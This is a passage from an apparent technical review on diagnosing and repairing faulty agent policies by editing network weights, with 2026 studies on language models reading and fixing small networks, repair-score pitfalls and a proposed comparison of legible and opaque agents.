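In a small experiment that scored diagnosis and repair separately, the two often came apart. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used networks of 1,218 weights that play a simple two-choice game repeatedly against an unknown opponent. The best possible policy can be calculated exactly, so there is no doubt about whether a repair succeeds. Crayton changed each network so that it chose the wrong action in one situation. A mid-sized language model then received the weights as text and had to state when the network first went wrong and supply corrected weights. It made three attempts at each of six networks:

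| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong or missing diagnosis | 2 | 11 |

According to the paper's text, no attempt with a wrong diagnosis repaired the network, but the paper's totals imply two repairs without a correct diagnosis. This is possible here because several policies are equally good, and a change elsewhere in the network can happen to produce one of them. More often, the model changed only one of the two weights that the intended correction required changing.

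The same language model worked out the complete policy from the weights in 62 of 66 attempts on other networks, so it could read these networks far better than it could repair them. Eighteen repair attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, but they show that a good score for understanding a network does not guarantee a repair.

A correct explanation can also suggest the wrong kind of repair. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied language models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. In all five model families, it found a direction in the activations that controlled the decision to ask. Changing the activations along this direction turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into correct actions, while changes along random directions had almost no effect.

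They then tried to make the correction permanent in two ways, using the same corrected examples and training recipe. One trained only the layers that the explanation had identified, and the other was ordinary imitation training. Training only those layers was reliably better in one family and worse in three, and in the fifth the result varied between runs. The researchers had written down a rule to predict where it would work, but both the rule and a revised version failed.

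This is one of the fairest comparisons, because the repairs differed mainly in whether the explanation guided them. The result agrees with what Hase and colleagues found when they edited facts: people can't reliably work out where to change a decision from knowing where the network makes it. Fixing an earlier fault, in which the models kept repeating questions the user had already answered, didn't require any such explanation. The models stopped once the surrounding software showed them their previous question.

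### Repairs that look better than they are

A high repair score does not prove that anyone repaired the original policy. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two failing agents, the source code of their tasks, and a recording of one attempt. In *Mountain Car*, one agent always pushed right instead of swinging back and forth, so it never reached the top of the hill. After Claude's best edit, it succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The other agent hovered its spacecraft above the ground instead of landing it. Claude's best edit raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 85.6%.

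Claude's diagnoses were correct but limited, and Kundu calls the edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". Claude had remembered textbook solutions to both tasks and written them into the networks. Nine of the ten edits switched off what the agent had learned. The tenth changed only 1.5% of the weights, but it also worked by overriding the old policy. This may be acceptable to a developer who only needs a car to climb this hill. The method would be much worse for an agent with many sound skills, or for a task with no textbook solution.

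Counting new failures separately from new successes helps expose such damage. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) describes a language model that edited how a robot policy represents 65 words and word fragments. On 765 reworded instructions, the edits fixed 48 failures and caused four new ones, raising success from 86.3% to 92.0%. The 430 results for instructions without the edited words did not change, and similar edits in random directions did not help, which is good evidence that the repair was selective.

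Average behaviour can also be misleading. For example, suppose a hotel has equal numbers of quiet and busy nights, and should charge $100 on quiet nights and $200 on busy ones. A policy that swaps the two prices would be wrong every night, even though its overall mix of prices would be correct.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, found a milder version of this in a hotel simulator. They gave a language model a faulty pricing policy and a report on how its prices differed from those of a benchmark policy in 12 kinds of situation. The language model could not see the benchmark's individual prices or the revenue. To measure how far apart two policies were, the researchers compared the share of the time, *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*), that each policy charged price *a*:

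distance = Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

This is 0 if the price mixes are identical and 2 if they have no prices in common. The last column below applies EvalXRL's formula to the revenue, without limiting the result to between 0 and 1:

| Policy | Revenue per room | Distance overall | Distance in the benchmark's situations | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty policy | 102.75 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
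| Simple conversion of the report into prices | 107.90 | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Automatic search | 98.91 | 0.21 | 0.33 | −0.64 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The automatic search matched the benchmark's prices most closely but earned less than the faulty policy. The language model's repair earned almost as much as the benchmark, but it moved the policy's price mix slightly further from the benchmark's in the situations the benchmark encountered. Neither distance compares the two policies' prices in each situation, so the automatic search's policy could still set many wrong prices despite its low distances.

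As a control, Zhu and Chang shuffled the report so that a true statement about one kind of situation appeared under another. With these shuffled reports, the language model's revenue fell to 94.30. The control used 10 fresh starts instead of 125, but the correct reports had already led to a revenue of 105.50 after five. The language model was therefore using the report's content. However, the simple conversion achieved most of the same gain, so having a language model interpret the report added little revenue.

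### The same fault in a legible and an opaque agent

No published study seems to have put the same fault into a legible agent and an opaque one and then spent equal effort repairing each. The SCoBots repair in *Pong* came close to this comparison, but the researchers did not retrain a pixel agent with the opponent masked.

In a related comparison by Crayton, the language model wrote new policies in two formats. All 20 policies were optimal when it wrote a readable list of states and rules that a program then turned into weights, but only 13 were when it had to write every weight itself. This suggests that a readable form prevents some mistakes, although Crayton considers the sample too small to establish a difference between the formats. Writing a new policy is also easier in one respect than repairing an old one, because there is no sound behaviour to preserve.

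A fair comparison could start with one policy in two forms. Researchers would train a network on named inputs until it had the fault, then copy it into a program, as VIPER and INTERPRETER do. Both agents would use the same inputs and behave similarly, so any difference in repair would mostly come from legibility. The researchers would have to check that the program still had the fault, because copying can remove a shortcut. They would also need a separate test for agents that see only pixels, where a legible design requires someone to build an object detector.

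The next step would be to assign people or coding models at random to one of the two forms and give them all the same time and computing power. They should be free to retrain the agent, override it or edit it, since banning retraining would favour the program. Some of those working on the network would get a post-hoc explanation, and others with either form would be told the fault. Suppose the average repair scores came out like this:

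| Help given | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 0.7 | not needed |
| Told the fault | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The program would be 0.3 ahead of the unexplained network but only 0.1 ahead of the explained one. It would also be 0.1 ahead when everyone knew the fault, which suggests that about a third of its original lead came from being easier to change and the rest from being easier to diagnose. In that case, a good explanation would remove most of the network's disadvantage.

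The repair score would not be enough by itself, because it compares each agent with its own fault-free version. If the clean network earned 100 points and the clean program 60, a perfect repair would score 1 for both, even though the repaired network would be much better at the task. The researchers would also have to report actual performance, off-target damage and results under altered conditions. They should also count the work done on each agent beforehand, such as labelling concepts for a legible agent or training an explanation method for an opaque one.

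Whether an agent is opaque depends on who is repairing it. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-6 Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. A coding model may therefore read fairly well a network that no person could follow, so a comparison that used only tiny networks could miss the advantage of a readable program.

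The choice of faults matters just as much, because faults like the *Pong* shortcut would favour the program, while faults like the CoinRun agent's would probably favour retraining.
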